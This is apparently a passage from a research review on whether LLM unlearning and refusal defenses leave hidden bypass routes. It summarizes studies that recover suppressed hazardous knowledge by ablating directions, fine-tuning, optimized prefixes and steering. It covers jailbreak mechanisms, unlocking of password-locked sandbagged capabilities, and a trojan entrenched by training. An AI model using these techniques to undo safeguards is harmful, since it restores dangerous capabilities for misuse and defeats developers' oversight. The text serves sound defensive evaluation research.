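If the first term reached zero, every harmful token would have the same state, which *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) calls a collapse to a single point. A state shared by every text carries no information about any of them. Since the states at one layer form a complete cut, later layers would have no other source of information about those texts, and no bypass route could exist for them. However, training only approaches this target, and the experiments below show that what remains matters a great deal.

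*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that pushing a model's internal states toward a random vector lowers its confidence in the next token. This would explain why RMU models produce nonsense on hazardous topics instead of refusing.

Representation rerouting has no fixed target. Zou and colleagues penalize any remaining similarity between the new state and the original one:

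$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RR}} = c_s \max\left(0,\ \cos\left(h(x_{\text{harmful}}),\, h'(x_{\text{harmful}})\right)\right) + c_r\,\lVert h'(x_{\text{harmless}}) - h(x_{\text{harmless}}) \rVert$$

The first term has no further effect once the two states are perpendicular. During training, $c_s$ falls from $\alpha$ to $\alpha/2$ while $c_r$ rises from 0 to $\alpha/2$, so training mostly disrupts harmful states at first and gives more weight to preserving other states later. Zou and colleagues apply the loss at layers 10 and 20. A model that refuses harmful requests would rarely enter the states they want to change, so they train on harmful answers with the requests deleted. They also tried RMU's fixed target, but training failed to converge.

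A state can be made perpendicular to its old value and still keep all its information. Suppose the original state is $(3, 4)$ and the new one is $(-4, 3)$. The cosine between them is 0, which satisfies the loss, but the new state still contains both numbers. Later layers that rely on the old arrangement would process them incorrectly. Adding a perpendicular vector ten times as long as the original state also lowers the cosine, to about 0.1, and leaves the original state in place.

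The second possibility fits what Zou and colleagues saw in Llama-3-8B. When they made the model continue a harmful answer, its states began to diverge from the original ones at layer 10 and often became much longer, although nothing in the loss requires longer states. They didn't test whether the changed states still contained the original ones. At layer 5 the states had hardly changed, so the early layers still process harmful text much as before.

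### Three explanations for recovered output

When harmful output returns after such training, there are at least three possible reasons:

- Unmasking: something that was blocking the old computation is gone, and the old computation resumes.
- Bypass: the old computation stays blocked, and a different one produces the output.
- Reteaching: the test itself gives the model the missing material, or teaches it some trick that raises its score.

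Only a bypass would support the second premise of the bypass argument. Unmasking is still a problem for the defender, but it doesn't require redundancy. Reteaching provides little evidence of what the defense left in the model.

A recovered test score could result from unmasking, a bypass or reteaching, so other evidence has to distinguish them. Unmasking should return internal states to roughly their original values, whereas a bypass should restore the output without doing so. Reteaching is less plausible when the test supplies less information. A model that never learned the material is a useful comparison.

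### RMU's added vector

The RMU version of Zephyr-7B, a small chat model, is the best-studied case. On hazardous prompts, its hidden states match the original model's until the layer that training targeted, where they diverge sharply and their norm becomes much larger. Roughly, the model adds the same large vector to the residual stream whenever the topic is hazardous, and this vector obscures the other information there.

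The average difference between the two models' states gives an estimate of this vector, with one direction for biology and one for cybersecurity. Removing both directions during a run makes the model fluent again and recovers about 71% of the lost score on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions and 45% on its cybersecurity questions. The states also return most of the way to their original directions and lengths. This is good evidence for unmasking, because there is no reason to expect a bypass to restore them.

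The unrecovered part is harder to interpret. After the added vector is removed, the model still gives fluent but wrong answers to some questions that the original model answered correctly. One guess is that RMU training redirected the output of neurons that used to supply hazardous knowledge, so removing the vector doesn't restore their contributions. Early checks of this idea were inconclusive.

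For biology, much of the apparently deeper loss turned out to be recoverable too. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, removed a separate direction at each layer instead of one direction everywhere. Accuracy rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's 64.4%, whereas they put the result for a single direction at 54.2%. They also tried several other ways of recovering the knowledge, and compared RMU with two methods that train on outputs: negative preference optimization (NPO), which makes given answers less likely, and DPO, a standard form of refusal training. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions, where guessing would score 25%:

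| Intervention | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Remove one direction per layer | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Remove selected weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tune on 5 hazardous samples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Add an optimized prefix to the prompt | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |

The first two interventions only delete things, so reteaching is unlikely to explain their results. Łucki and colleagues chose weights that mattered for hazardous text but not for general knowledge. Deleting these weights, 0.9% of the total, raised the score in RMU by 24 points, although it might have been expected to destroy any remaining hazardous knowledge. The weights had apparently been suppressing that knowledge.

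The knowledge seems to survive in the RMU model's weights but not appear in its hidden states. Łucki and colleagues applied the model's final readout to the hidden state at each layer to see whether the right answer was already there. The answer became readable at layer 19 in the original model, but accuracy stayed close to guessing at every layer of the RMU model. So the computation that would produce the answer never gets usable input, rather than producing an answer that is suppressed at the end.

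RMU's design makes that computation easy to restart. *The WMDP Benchmark* found it sufficient to train the target layer and the two layers before it. Zephyr-7B has 32 layers, so 29 can keep their original weights and work as before once the added vector is gone. NPO was harder to undo by every method in the table, but it also damaged the model's general knowledge more.

### Relearning from harmless text

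A small amount of further training can also bring unlearned material back. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU model on ten samples of ordinary biology text, chosen to be separate from the hazardous material, and its accuracy on 1,273 questions about dangerous biology rose to 61.6%. The ten samples could hardly have contained the answers to that many questions.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, applied several unlearning methods that lower the probability of the unwanted text, then fine-tuned the models on general articles that didn't answer the test questions. A language model graded the models' answers from 1 to 10. For one of the methods, the average score was 5.92 before unlearning, 1.67 after unlearning and 5.2 after the fine-tuning.

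The grader scored answers on relevance and usefulness, and the unlearned models often wrote garbled text. Some of the increase could therefore come from restored fluency rather than restored knowledge.

A smaller experiment by Hu and colleagues is more convincing:

1. They trained a model to memorize lists of common names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark".
2. They unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair.
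3. They fine-tuned it on the beginnings of the lists, each cut off right after "Anthony".

The relearning step never showed the model the name "Mark", but "Mark" returned after "Anthony". The longest relearning run brought the pair back in 100% of tests with seven repetitions of it in the original lists, 23% with three, and 0% with one. Relearning on gibberish brought it back in only 9% of tests. The link between the names must have survived unlearning, because nothing in the relearning text could have taught it. This supports the unmasking explanation, at least for the methods that train on outputs.

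Hu and colleagues could easily restore multiple-choice answers in a model treated with RMU, especially when they knew which layer the defense had targeted, but they couldn't get the model to complete sentences from the unlearned material. Choosing the right letter is much easier than writing the text, so recovering multiple-choice answers doesn't establish that a usable harmful capability has come back.

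It is also unclear what in the new text triggers relearning. Hu and colleagues found that related text worked better than unrelated text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes most of the effect to shared sentence structure and only a limited part to topic. Varying the sentence structure of the material to be forgotten made relearning less effective. If sentence structure is the main trigger, relearning may partly undo a learned reaction to a certain form of sentence, which would again be unmasking.

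### Tests that supply part of the answer

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, object that such tests can create the knowledge they are meant to detect. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about fictitious authors. Phi-1.5 was released before these authors were invented, so its original training could not have included them. Its accuracy on other questions from the same collection still rose significantly, presumably because it had learned regularities in how the questions and answers were written.

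This is a serious problem for tests that fine-tune on one part of a question set and measure accuracy on another. It is less of a problem for the ten-sample result, since the smallest set that Feng and colleagues used was ten times as large. Feng and colleagues describe the 62.4% in the table above as coming from ordinary samples, but Łucki and colleagues report that those five samples were hazardous, which makes that figure weaker evidence. The problem barely affects the "Anthony Mark" experiment.

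Feng and colleagues make a similar argument about the optimized prefix. Its 100 tokens, from a vocabulary of about 32,000, could store at most roughly 1,500 bits. Encoding the correct answers to 55% of the biology questions would take about 1,430 bits, so in principle the prefix could have contained them all. But Łucki and colleagues optimized the prefix on six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits, and it isn't clear how the prefix would have come to encode answers to the other 1,267.

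A prefix can also raise the score of a model that never underwent unlearning. Feng and colleagues made a copy of a small Llama model memorize the test questions, then optimized a prefix on that copy using seven of the questions. When they gave the prefix to the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix either carried answers over from the copy or made the model better at multiple-choice questions. In both cases, a similar gain in an unlearned model needn't mean that its old knowledge has returned.

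Their strongest objection is that measured recovery depends on the form of the answer. With the optimized prefix, the RMU model scored 53.9% when they read off its preferred letter, but only 26.3% when they checked the answer it wrote out. Fine-tuning showed a similar gap, mainly for NPO. Multiple-choice scores may therefore overstate how much knowledge came back. The 64.7% from removing directions has the same weakness, because Łucki and colleagues scored it by letter.

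### Noise in every layer

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, try to remove the information itself, using a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The stability term preserves performance on harmless text, and the ascent term makes harmful answers less likely. The noise term pushes the model's internal states on harmful text, layer by layer, toward random noise that doesn't depend on the text. Unlike RMU's target, the noise is not a single vector that an attacker could estimate and subtract.

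To find out which layers the defense needs, Rosati and colleagues repeated the defense training on Llama-2-7B while keeping some layers at their original weights. They then attacked each version by fine-tuning it on harmful answers, with every layer trainable again. The table shows a classifier's average harmfulness score, from 0 to 1:

| Layers kept unchanged during the defense | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 1,000 examples, doubled learning rate |
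|---|---|---|---|
| No defense at all | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Last layer | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The protection disappears when the lowest layers are kept unchanged. Some of the other results are probably noisy. In one attack, keeping only the last layer unchanged gives a score of 0.67, but keeping layers 20 to 31 unchanged, which includes the last layer, gives 0.13.

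The lower layers may still compute features useful for harmful answers, which fine-tuning teaches the upper layers to use again. But a control in the same study suggests another explanation. Rosati and colleagues also attacked a network with random weights, and after 10,000 examples it scored 0.86, so the classifier evidently gives high scores to a model that has only learned to imitate the attack data. The defended model scored just 0.12, although a model that only lacked information should learn at least as easily as a random network. The defense must therefore also obstruct learning from this kind of data, and leaving the lower layers unchanged may remove that obstruction.

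The weaker attack is more informative. After 1,000 examples, the random network scored 0.46, while the model with unchanged lower layers scored 0.73. That model must have had something to build on, though perhaps little more than the ability to write English. Rosati and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's states whether a text was harmful. Attacks didn't make these classifiers more accurate, which suggests that fine-tuning reuses information already in the model, although recognizing harmful text is different from being able to write it.

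The study supports reuse of old features over pure reteaching, but it can't distinguish unmasking from a bypass. If the upper layers learn to use old features in a new way, the attacker would have built a bypass rather than unmasked a spare route that already existed. The defense fails against higher learning rates with more data, and against harmful questions from a different dataset than the one used to train it.

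### Editing the states of a rerouted model

The clearest test of rerouting itself used harmless questions. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, trained models to answer elementary science questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password. This gave them a hidden ability that they could measure exactly. They computed the direction $v$ that separates states with the password from states without it, and set each state's position along $v$ to its average value with the password, $t^*$:

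$$h \mapsto h - (h \cdot v)\,v + t^* v$$

Directional ablation is the special case $t^* = 0$. Making this edit at five layers recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden accuracy in eleven models with up to 32 billion parameters.

Le and colleagues then applied representation rerouting to the states a 1.5-billion-parameter model produces without the password. Recovery from the same edit was now −11%, compared with +99% for the plain lock, so accuracy fell slightly below the locked level. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. More flexible edits also failed, including one that brought the states very close to the values they have with the password.

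They conclude that the later layers reroute the states again on every run and so undo any fixed edit made earlier. That is plausible, but they don't test it directly. An edit fitted to average states might also miss the small differences between questions that the right answer depends on.

Le and colleagues describe the ability as gated, not destroyed, partly because the plain lock comes back when they remove the rerouting adapter. An adapter is a small set of added weights, trained while the original ones stay fixed, so removing it restores the earlier model by construction. This shows that the old weights are still there, but not that the rerouted model can use them. Their stronger reason is that, even with the adapter in place, the model still answers almost as well as before when given the password, so the old computation still works on inputs that the defense doesn't cover.

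A rerouted model released by another group seemed easier to unlock. The edit recovered 89% of the hidden accuracy when Le and colleagues scored only the model's preferred answer letter, and 94% to 99% when the model generated its answer. But much of the generated text was incoherent, with a coherence score of 0.45 compared with about 1.0 when the model had the password. When only coherent answers were counted, recovery was 35%. Le and colleagues didn't examine which parts of the model produced the answers, so the recovery could reflect partial unmasking or a bypass.

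These results cover only fixed edits and fine-tuning. Le and colleagues acknowledge that attacks tailored to each input get harmful answers from rerouted models.

### Which components produce the recovered output

Showing that a bypass exists would require comparing the components that produce harmful text in the original model with those that produce it in the defended model after a successful attack. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no such experiment.

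The closest studies address other questions. *TraceRouter++* (2026) traces harmful content through language and image models to build a defense. It reports that the content spreads from one layer through a very small set of later units, which would leave few spare routes. However, its map excludes benign units and background connections, so it would look sparse even if weaker routes existed.

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) examines how asking a model to play a role weakens its refusals. Swapping the output of a single middle layer's attention or MLP between two versions of a prompt sometimes changed the refusal rate by more than 20 percentage points. But the paper cautions that such effects don't reveal what a component does or which route its influence takes to the answer. Likewise, swaps in a rerouted model could identify components that matter for a recovered answer,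 but further tests would have to show whether those components had taken over from others.

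## Whether a search over prompts, activations or weights would find a route

A bypass route is useful to an attacker only if some search can find it, and how hard that is depends on what the attacker can change. Someone who uses a model through a chat window can only try different prompts. Someone with a copy of the weights can also change the model's activations, the numbers that make up its internal states, while it runs, or search over the weights by training the model further.

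| Search | What it can reach | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Only states that some text produces | The model gives the output on a real input |
| Activations | Any state at the edited layers | Later layers can turn some state into the output |
| Weights | Any computation that fits the architecture | A modified copy of the model can give the output |

Each search in the table can, in principle, do whatever the one above it can. If a prompt works, an attacker with access to the activations could record the states it produces and insert them directly. An attacker who can change the weights can often write a fixed activation edit into them.

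A successful search over activations or weights doesn't show that a prompt would also work. An activation search may succeed with a state that no text produces, and it tends to favor directions with inflated effects. A weight search may create the route it finds. Fail-closed training gave models new ways to refuse, so training on harmful answers could presumably give them new ways to comply.

### States that no prompt produces

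Steering adds a fixed vector to the residual stream at every token. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that prompts almost never reproduce the resulting states. If prompts have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and each produces one state at a given layer and position. These states are isolated points in a continuous space, so a prompt can match a steered state only if steering lands exactly on one of them.

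The proof treats the squared distance between a steered state and a prompt's state as a function of the model's weights. For the transformers it considers, this function is so smooth that it is either zero for all weights or zero only for a set of weights that random initialization has no chance of picking. Constructing weights for which the distance isn't zero rules out the first case. According to earlier work, the weights still have no chance of landing in that set after ordinary training. The result covers difference-in-means vectors, such as the usual refusal direction. Even a vector chosen to force a match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next.

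However, the theorem concerns only exact matches. It builds on a result that two different prompts almost surely never produce exactly the same state either, yet a model usually gives the same answer to a request with a typo as to one without. An attacker needs a state close enough that the later layers respond the same way, and Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work.

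In three models with roughly 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, they searched the vocabulary token by token for text whose states were nearest to the steered ones. The search usually returned the original prompt, to which the model responded normally. They also tested prompts that overcame refusal in the smallest Llama model. The states these prompts produced were farther from the steered states than those of the plain request, though the prompts were also much longer, which could account for some of the distance. A prompt can have the same effect as steering without producing the same states, so failing to find one that matches a steered state doesn't show that a model is safe from prompts.

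The gap between the two searches can be large. One simple prompt attack worked on 93% of harmful requests with Llama-3-8B, but on none with a version that had undergone latent adversarial training. Steering still worked on 91% with that version. (These figures count answers without refusal phrases, whether or not the answers were useful.)

### All three searches on the same models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, ran five prompt attacks and six attacks on activations or weights against 65 versions of Llama-3-8B. Eight unlearning methods had suppressed the models' knowledge of hazardous biology. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions (25% is guessing) for the best version from some of the methods:

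| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| Representation Noising | 29 | 30 | 65 |

With representation rerouting, prompts recovered 2 points and the strongest tampering recovered 40. The defense therefore helps when people can reach the model only through prompts, which the last column alone would not show.

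The prompt figures are lower bounds, though. Che and colleagues required each attack text to work for every question, so that it couldn't succeed by forcing one particular answer. A search tailored to each question might do better.

Fine-tuning was especially effective. With at most 16 updates and 128 examples, it recovered more than 30 points for every method that had preserved the model's general abilities. Some of the training text came from biology papers, but relearning from them can't explain much of the recovery, because a single update restored over 25 points for six of the eight methods.

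A developer could still use a weight search, such as fine-tuning, as a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might achieve. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions, and at least as well as a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60.

It is less clear that the attacks use the same routes. Three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in attack success, which Che and colleagues take as a sign of related mechanisms. But their 65 versions include snapshots from different stages of training, and a half-trained defense may simply be weak against every attack. They gave less weight to versions with poor unlearning, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They also caution that prompt attacks and tampering may work differently inside the model.

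### Whether the search has a slope to follow

Most automated searches use gradients. A search over activations or weights can follow the gradient directly. Text comes in whole tokens, so a prompt search can use the gradient only as a hint about which token replacements to try. It can't try every possible prompt, since there are far more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe, as Che and colleagues point out.

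A gradient leads to a spare route only if using the route slightly more changes the output slightly. Here is a toy example. Let $a$ be what the usual route contributes to a harmful output, and let $b$ be the signal that drives a spare route. In one model the spare route always acts, and in the other it is silent until $b$ exceeds 1:

$$\text{output} = a + \tfrac{1}{3}b \qquad\qquad \text{output} = a + 2\max(0,\ b-1)$$

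| Value of $b$ | Extra output, always acting | Extra output, silent below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Both spare routes yield 0.40 at $b = 1.2$. A search that starts at $b = 0$ and increases $b$ in small steps can find the route that always acts. The silent route has zero gradient at $b = 0$, so the search gets no signal to change $b$. Its slope is 2 past the threshold, so a search that gets that far can easily follow the gradient.

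This suggests that compensation that is already active is easier to find than a silent backup. Much of the compensation researchers have measured seems to be already active, given the affine law and the GPT-2 backups that help before anyone removes the name movers. But a defender's training follows gradients too. If it penalizes harmful output and not just one internal pattern, it can weaken a spare route that is already active, but a silent route gives neither the attacker nor the defender a gradient to follow.

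Real thresholds are probably less of an obstacle than the toy model implies. A search can take large steps or start from many places, and some neurons have smooth activation functions that leave a small slope below the threshold. Changes made for other reasons may also raise $b$. Liu and Chen's gradient-based search often succeeded through planted silent units. But the units' thresholds were only slightly above the natural range, and the search could set activations directly. A prompt search would have needed a text that activated the units, and none of the test prompts did.

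### From one token to a whole answer

Even a small error rate per token can ruin a long answer. Suppose a bypass route gives an acceptable token 99% of the time and an answer requires 200 acceptable tokens in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of a complete answer is $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$. At 95% per token, it is $0.95^{200} \approx 0.00004$. A route that does well on a one-token test could therefore still rarely produce a complete answer.

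That calculation is too strict. Most wrong tokens don't ruin an answer, because a sentence can still make sense with an odd word in it and a model can correct its mistakes. Many tokens are also ordinary grammar that the defense doesn't affect. If only 20 of the 200 tokens depend on the bypass, a 95% success rate per token gives a complete answer 36% of the time. An attacker can also try again, and with a 13% chance per attempt, ten independent attempts would have about a 75% chance of at least one success.

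The errors are also not independent, because once an answer is under way, the text so far makes the next harmful token more likely. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-3-8B complied with about 9% of plain harmful requests but continued about 49% of harmful answers that had already begun.

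Representation rerouting may take effect more strongly as a model writes more harmful text. Zou and colleagues trained the defense on harmful answers, so the model's states may increasingly resemble those it disrupts. Le and colleagues got incoherent text after editing a rerouted model's states, which is consistent with this.

I expect weak routes to be much less useful for longer answers, but measuring how much less requires experiments on full answers.

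### Changed paths in attacked prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) looked directly for changes in computation during successful jailbreaks. They compared 30 attack prompts with harmless prompts in Llama-2-7B-chat. They approximated each MLP with a transcoder, a network that reproduces the MLP's output using a large set of features. For each prompt, they then graphed how features in the first six layers influenced one another. They took the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph and measured how much their strength changed under the attack.

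Four of the 30 attacks succeeded. The change in path strength correlated with success at 0.46 ($p = 0.010$), while three other measures, such as how many features the attack suppressed, did not correlate significantly. Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks send computation along alternative pathways around safety mechanisms.

The evidence for this is very thin. The correlation fell to 0.21 ($p = 0.258$) when the graphs were extended to 16 layers. The paper attributes the drop to poor transcoders in the added layers, but its figures show that two of the original six were also poor, explaining only 21% and 44% of the variance. The larger sample in the appendix has 500 more pairs and 42 successes, but it can neither confirm nor refute the correlation. Its path measure is exactly zero for every pair because the two graphs in a pair had no path in common to compare, which leaves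 the measure undefined.

It is also unclear how many of the four attacks succeeded, because Wagle and colleagues generated only 10 tokens of each answer and counted any answer without refusal wording as a success. One of these answers began "As a responsible and ethical AI language", which sounds like the start of a refusal, although they report that a longer version went on to give technical content.

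To test whether the new features caused the successes, they ablated the three most active ones in each case. All four attacks still succeeded. They attribute this to redundancy and say other features became more active in response, but give no figures. The three features made up only about 15% of the newly appearing activity, and a very active feature may have little effect on the output, as they acknowledge. The attacks would also have survived if the ablated features had never contributed to them.

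A more basic problem is that the study compares an attack prompt with a harmless one. The two ask for different things, so some paths should change even if the attack doesn't avoid any safeguard. Comparing the attack with a plain harmful request that the model refuses would be more informative. The study also can't show a bypass of a representation-level defense, because the model had only ordinary safety training.

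### The defender's own search

Defenders can search over activations too, and latent adversarial training is built on such a search. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\ y_i\big)$$

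Here $f_\theta$ is the layers below the chosen point and $g_\theta$ is the layers above it. The inner search finds the change $\delta_i$, of length at most $\epsilon$, that most increases the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the desired answer $y_i$. The outer step then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that loss.

Casper and colleagues know that no input can produce some of these states, but they count this as an advantage because the search may expose a failure even when nobody has thought of the prompt that triggers it. They aim to protect against unforeseen inputs, not against people who can edit activations, so steering's 91% success rate doesn't contradict their argument.

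Another reason to search activations is that it takes less computation. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their version needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model than a method that searches for attack prompts during training. Their search changes the activations at the prompt's tokens in four layers to steer the model toward a specific harmful answer. Combined with refusal training and changes to the token embeddings, it reduced attack success rates in six tests on Llama-3-8B from 9–49% to 0–7%. Refusal training alone had already reduced them to 0–14%, so the search accounts for only part of the improvement.

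In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) partly explain why training against artificial states should help with real prompts. Their explanation covers changes to the embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. They prove an upper limit on the error an attacker can cause by altering the input, and this limit falls as training allows larger changes to the embeddings. The proof covers only simplified linear transformers solving regression problems. In experiments on six real language models, a training method based on the theory works better than the standard one, but this is weaker support for the explanation itself.

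Using a search during training doesn't always help. *SecPO* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that a model reads. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on fixed examples of such text, attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time. With six versions that searched over embeddings instead, they succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time. Casper and colleagues also found that their method was sensitive to the choice of layer and that in some runs it entrenched a trojan, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers.

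Earlier versions may also have searched too narrowly. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that they find only one direction per training step, so the model keeps training against similar failures. Their method looks for many directions at once. It adds each one to an early layer, records the average shift this causes in a later layer, and makes the shifts the columns of a matrix $C$. It then maximizes the nuclear norm of $C$, which is large when the shifts are strong and point in different directions. For example, two identical shifts of length 1 give a norm of about 1.41, while two perpendicular ones give 2.

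The wider search seems to help. Under one attack, Qwen2.5-7B had an average harmfulness score of 23 out of 100 with no extra training, 19 to 20 with four earlier methods, and 6 with the new one. Training on the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training on all 512, so variety seems to matter more than number. However, the model also refused 12.5% of harmless but borderline requests, up from 5.6%.

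Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like the earlier ones, explores only straight-line changes near a model's ordinary states. If a silent route activates only beyond that range, the search never triggers it and the training does not correct it.

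## How one could show that no route is left

A search that finds a route proves that the route exists. A search that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place. To show that no route is left, a defender has to establish a claim about all inputs of some kind:

$$\text{for every } x \in X:\quad M(x) \notin H$$

The claim is that no input in the class $X$ makes the model $M$ produce an output in $H$, the set of harmful outputs. One successful attack refutes it. Failed attacks can't prove it unless they cover every input in $X$, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about $10^{90}$ prompts of just 20 tokens.

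The claim is stronger than "the model has no backup components" because it covers the model's original computation as well as any substitute. A defender who proved it therefore wouldn't need to know how many routes there are. But $H$ needs an exact definition, and nobody has one for harm. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest a workaround, which they illustrate with buggy code. A fixed second model is given the output and a fixed question, and the output counts as buggy if the reply ends in "YES". This makes the claim precise, but the second model's mistakes become part of the definition.

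### What a run of failed attacks establishes

Suppose that a random input triggers harmful output with probability $p$. The chance that $n$ independent trials all turn out harmless is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still gives such a clean record a 5% chance is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Zero successes in $n$ trials therefore put the rate below about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. A clean record on 100 requests is compatible with a rate of 3%. A clean record on a million is compatible with 3 in a million, which would still mean 3,000 harmful answers if users sent a billion requests of the same kind.

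Passing a random test is evidence only about inputs of the same kind as those tested. Suppose a model answers harmful requests only when they contain one particular string of 20 tokens. Random strings would match it about once in $10^{90}$ attempts, so the model would pass any random test that anyone could run, but a person who knows the string would succeed every time. Jailbreaks are a milder case of this problem, since people choose them because they work.

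Most attack results don't meet the conditions of the formula. When an attacker adjusts each attempt based on the last one, the attempts aren't independent samples from a fixed distribution. If such an attack fails, the defender learns that this method failed with this much effort, but can't easily turn that into a rate.

### Estimating rates too small to observe

Wu and Hilton asked whether one can estimate rates far below $3/n$. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal strings and jumbled Spanish words. For each kind, they picked 256 tokens that each had a probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ of being the model's top-ranked token. They found the true probabilities by running each model on $2^{32}$ inputs, about 4.3 billion, but allowed each estimation method only $2^{16}$, or 65,536, runs. With that budget, plain sampling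 would almost never produce the token.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution $q$, which favors inputs likely to trigger the token, and corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right]$$

If $q$ makes an input 1,000 times as likely as $p$ does, a success on that input counts as one thousandth of a success. This correction is exact, but the method has to find inputs that trigger the token, which is no easier than a prompt attack. The estimate is zero if the search finds none.

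A second approach makes its estimate without looking for triggers. It collects the model's final states on $n$ ordinary inputs, splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. The estimate is the share of the resulting $n^2$ artificial states that would produce the token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

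Importance sampling was more accurate in these experiments, but Wu and Hilton see more promise in methods that don't search for inputs that produce the output. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A defender would want a similar estimate for harmful output that no search can elicit.

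Such an estimate is poorly suited to silent routes, though. A silent route leaves no trace in the sampled states unless a sample activates it, so a distribution fitted to those samples would probably not reflect it.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) breaks the rare event into steps. If a tenth of states pass the first threshold, a tenth of those pass the second, and so on, nine steps reach a probability of $10^{-9}$. When Parulekar and Liu penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the artificial-state method in the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates much more, the artificial-state method could do better because it tends to overestimate. They also note that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens, which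 is the worst error for a safety estimate.

Both studies estimate the probability of a single next token in a small model. Wu and Hilton suggest one way to extend such an estimate to all inputs, by choosing a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model might meet. To show that no input produces the token, the estimate would have to be lower than the probability of the least likely input. For uniformly random 20-token prompts, that probability is about $10^{-90}$, which is 81 orders of magnitude below the rarest event in either study.

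### Removing components until nothing grows

A defender could try to cover all components instead of all inputs. Conditional co-ablation ranks components by how much more they matter once a chosen set is removed. The defender could repeatedly remove the set and add to it the component whose importance increased most, stopping when no component's importance increases.

The loop can stop too early. Suppose that any one of three heads, A, B or C, is enough to produce the output. Once A is gone, removing either B or C alone does not change the output, because the other still produces it. Neither head has grown in importance, so the loop ends with two working routes left. Only removing B and C together would reveal them.

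*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a related problem. In its example, a small logical circuit has three parts, and removing any one of them breaks the function. But removing two particular parts together leaves the function intact, because those two only cancel each other. Someone who tested only single removals would wrongly conclude that all three parts are essential.

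A defender who wants to rule out such cases has to test sets of components, and the number of sets grows quickly:

| Heads removed together | Possible sets in GPT-2 small (144 heads) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10,296 |
| 3 | 487,344 |
| 4 | 17,178,876 |
| 10 | about $7.7 \times 10^{14}$ |

At 100 sets per second, testing all the triples would take under an hour and a half, and testing all the sets of ten would take about 240,000 years. Ten is a realistic size, since the name-copying circuit has three name movers and eight documented backups. The table also leaves out GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons, which form about 680 million pairs.

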